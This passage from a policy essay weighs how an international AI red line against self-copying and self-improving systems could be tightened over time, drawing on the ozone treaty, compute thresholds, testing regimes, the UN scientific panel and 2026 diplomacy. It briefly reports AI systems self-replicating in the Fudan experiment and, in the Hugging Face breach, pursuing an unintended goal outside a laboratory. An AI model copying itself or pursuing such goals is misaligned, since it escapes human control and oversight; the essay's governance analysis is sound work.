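The two-thirds vote is better than the opt-out rule only if leaving the treaty has serious consequences. If the outvoted host state leaves, the new test binds 59 states and four hosts, and the state that left is also free of the original ban. Under the opt-out rule, it would have stayed bound by everything except the new test.

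Neither rule covers the first 75 days. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within about two months, so a company could release a new system before the deadline. The treaty could let the assessment body impose a test immediately, which would lapse after 120 days unless the parties had adopted it. The same vote or opt-out procedure should let the parties drop a test that turns out to be pointless, as American officials relaxed the early limits on recombinant DNA.

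### Who could assess the risks

The UN already has a scientific panel that could do part of this work. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel produces annual reports and shorter briefs on new issues. The UN does not review or approve its findings, so governments don't negotiate them line by line the way they do with the IPCC's summaries.

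The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also work quickly. It published a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, within months of the incident. It found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also warns that attention has to move from models to agents, whose failures could spread across borders.

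But the panel's reports must not prescribe policy, and they cover only non-military AI. The panel could describe a new route to self-replication, but recommending the success rate at which a ban should apply would probably exceed its mandate. That makes it closer to the IPCC than to the ozone treaty's technology panel, which tells governments what an industry can do and by when. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies must be free from political influence but attentive enough to politics that governments can use their work. Giving the panel more power would put that freedom at risk, because governments would have more reason to interfere if its advice could stop a product from going on sale.

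A second assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, focuses on the risks of advanced AI. Britain published the first edition in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also co-chairs the UN panel. The report is not formally linked to any decision about a limit.

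Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) recounts a difficulty the panel raised in its first report, that policymakers need scientific evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. Both assessments face this difficulty, so an assessment body for a red line would need permission to recommend a test while the evidence is still incomplete.

The panel must present its findings at every session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the Dialogue has no power to make decisions. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed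 into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. After the first session, governments still disagreed about what AI governance should cover and which institutions it needs. The Dialogue could produce the request for a red line, but someone else would have to write and adopt it.

### Adjustable thresholds in treaty proposals

Most proposed AI treaties set their limits in training computation, the quantity the EU uses for its systemic-risk rules. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals and found thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add further tiers. In a draft by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could build models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could build one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Companies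 have since trained models well beyond that figure, so the ban would now prohibit products already in wide use.

The proposed thresholds are meant to change as developers learn to do more with less computation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about computation thresholds in general, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. Few parliaments could act that often, so governments would have to delegate the decision or agree in advance on a schedule for lowering the threshold.

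Computation is an attractive basis for a threshold because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which a few companies supply and inspectors can count, but it is a poor measure of any one dangerous ability. Both models in the Fudan experiment were trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold at the EU's level would have missed them. Heim and Koessler treat computation as an "initial filter". The sample red line could use it to select which models must be tested, then use the test results to determine which ones a company may release.

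Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty along these lines. Above a computation threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give the institutes much more power than they have now. Some tests require secret information or full access to a model. An institute may be able to run those only on models from its own country, so governments would have to trust one another's results. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

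Tests also provide weaker evidence of danger than a pause would require. The review cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous in practice. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would persuade sceptical officials, such as a trial of whether novices succeed with a model's help. Such trials are slow, so they are hard to combine with a review every couple of months.

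### Diplomacy in late 2026

Guterres called for a framework within a year at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These proposals cover most of what an adjustable red line needs, but he did not propose a rule for changing the baselines. His term ends at the end of the year, so the work would fall to a successor whom governments had not yet chosen.

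Separately, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, amid a dispute over American limits on chip exports. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the talks.

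The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of "major military actions". The first wording would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

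Even the narrower wording goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both governments stand by Bessent's account, the scope has widened in two years without a treaty, a review date or a vote. But the understanding has no published definitions or inspections, so either government could narrow its scope again just as easily. The UN panel could not assess the understanding because of the limit on its mandate.

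Britain's proposal is the closest in subject to the sample red line. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of systems that improve themselves without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good.

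The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Those standards could serve as the compact's annex if the compact referred to them and let the institutes update them. But the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. A compact with principles but no procedure for updating the standards would depend on each later host to take up the subject again.

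### How far the ozone comparison holds

CFC makers could give up their product because they expected to sell a substitute. Some AI red lines also leave companies with products to sell. Few customers need a chatbot that copies itself without permission, so the sample ban on such copying would probably cost companies less than a ban on AI that improves AI, which has no obvious replacement. The comparison with ozone is therefore stronger for the ban on copying.

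Like CFCs, the most capable AI models come from a handful of companies. But while closing a CFC plant ends its supply, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone with suitable computers can go on running and modifying the model. Tightening a ban after publication may come too late for that model, which is a reason to set strict tests for openly published systems from the start.

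Verification is also harder for AI. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production because the gas reached their instruments in South Korea and Japan. An AI system that copies itself to a rented server leaves no such airborne trace. Inspectors can find large data centres by their chips and power use, but they would need access to the software to know what it was doing.

CFCs also had little military value, but an AI agent that spreads between computers could be useful in a cyberattack, so armed forces would want an exemption. Judging by methyl bromide, such an exemption could outlast the rest of the phase-out. Rivals would also struggle to check that a system built under it stayed inside a military network.

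The ozone procedure in its current form is too slow for AI, because its two six-month waits normally make an adjustment take at least a year. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold that was right when proposed would be three times too high when it took effect. The parties could allow for expected progress, as Japan's Top Runner officials do, and choose 0.33 × 10²⁵ if the right figure today is 10²⁵. But if their forecast was wrong, the threshold could burden harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

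### Would states accept limits that others can tighten?

The obvious objection to this design is that the governments that matter most would refuse to sign it. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to the White House pool report in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave more room for national rules or a deal with China. Either position rules out letting 40 other governments vote on what American companies may release. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026),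 but that does not mean he would accept being outvoted.

Governments have given others narrow powers to change technical rules that bind them. Members of the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IMO have all done this, within a purpose they had already accepted. The sample red line is similar, because the parties could only add tests for a behaviour they had agreed to forbid. Moving the tests from release to training would be a much bigger change, since it could halt a company's most important project. The sample therefore sets out the steps for that move in the original text, so that a government can see the strictest stage of the ban before it joins.

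Voting rules can protect the states with the most to lose. Suppose a change needed the support of two-thirds of the parties and a majority of the five host states. The new test in the example would still pass, with four hosts in favor and one against, but three hosts could block it. The ozone treaty gives rich and developing countries a similar protection. The risk is that the host states share an interest in weak tests.

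A smaller agreement avoids the problem of being outvoted. The campaign group PauseAI puts the United States and China first, followed by the EU. With two parties, both must agree to every change, so tightening would depend on the sort of leaders' meetings that produced the Shenzhen understanding. Other states could join later on the terms already in force. To encourage them to join, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body certify countries that meet its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would put pressure on countries that import their AI, but much less on the United States and China, which make most of it.

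All these replies address a government that accepts the ban but fears losing control of it. They would do little to persuade one that wants no limit at all, and a treaty might have to accept the opt-out rule to keep its members. The state whose companies matter most could then opt out. The treaty could at least require that state to publish its reasons and its companies' results on the test it had refused, so that other governments could decide whether to allow those companies' systems into their own markets.
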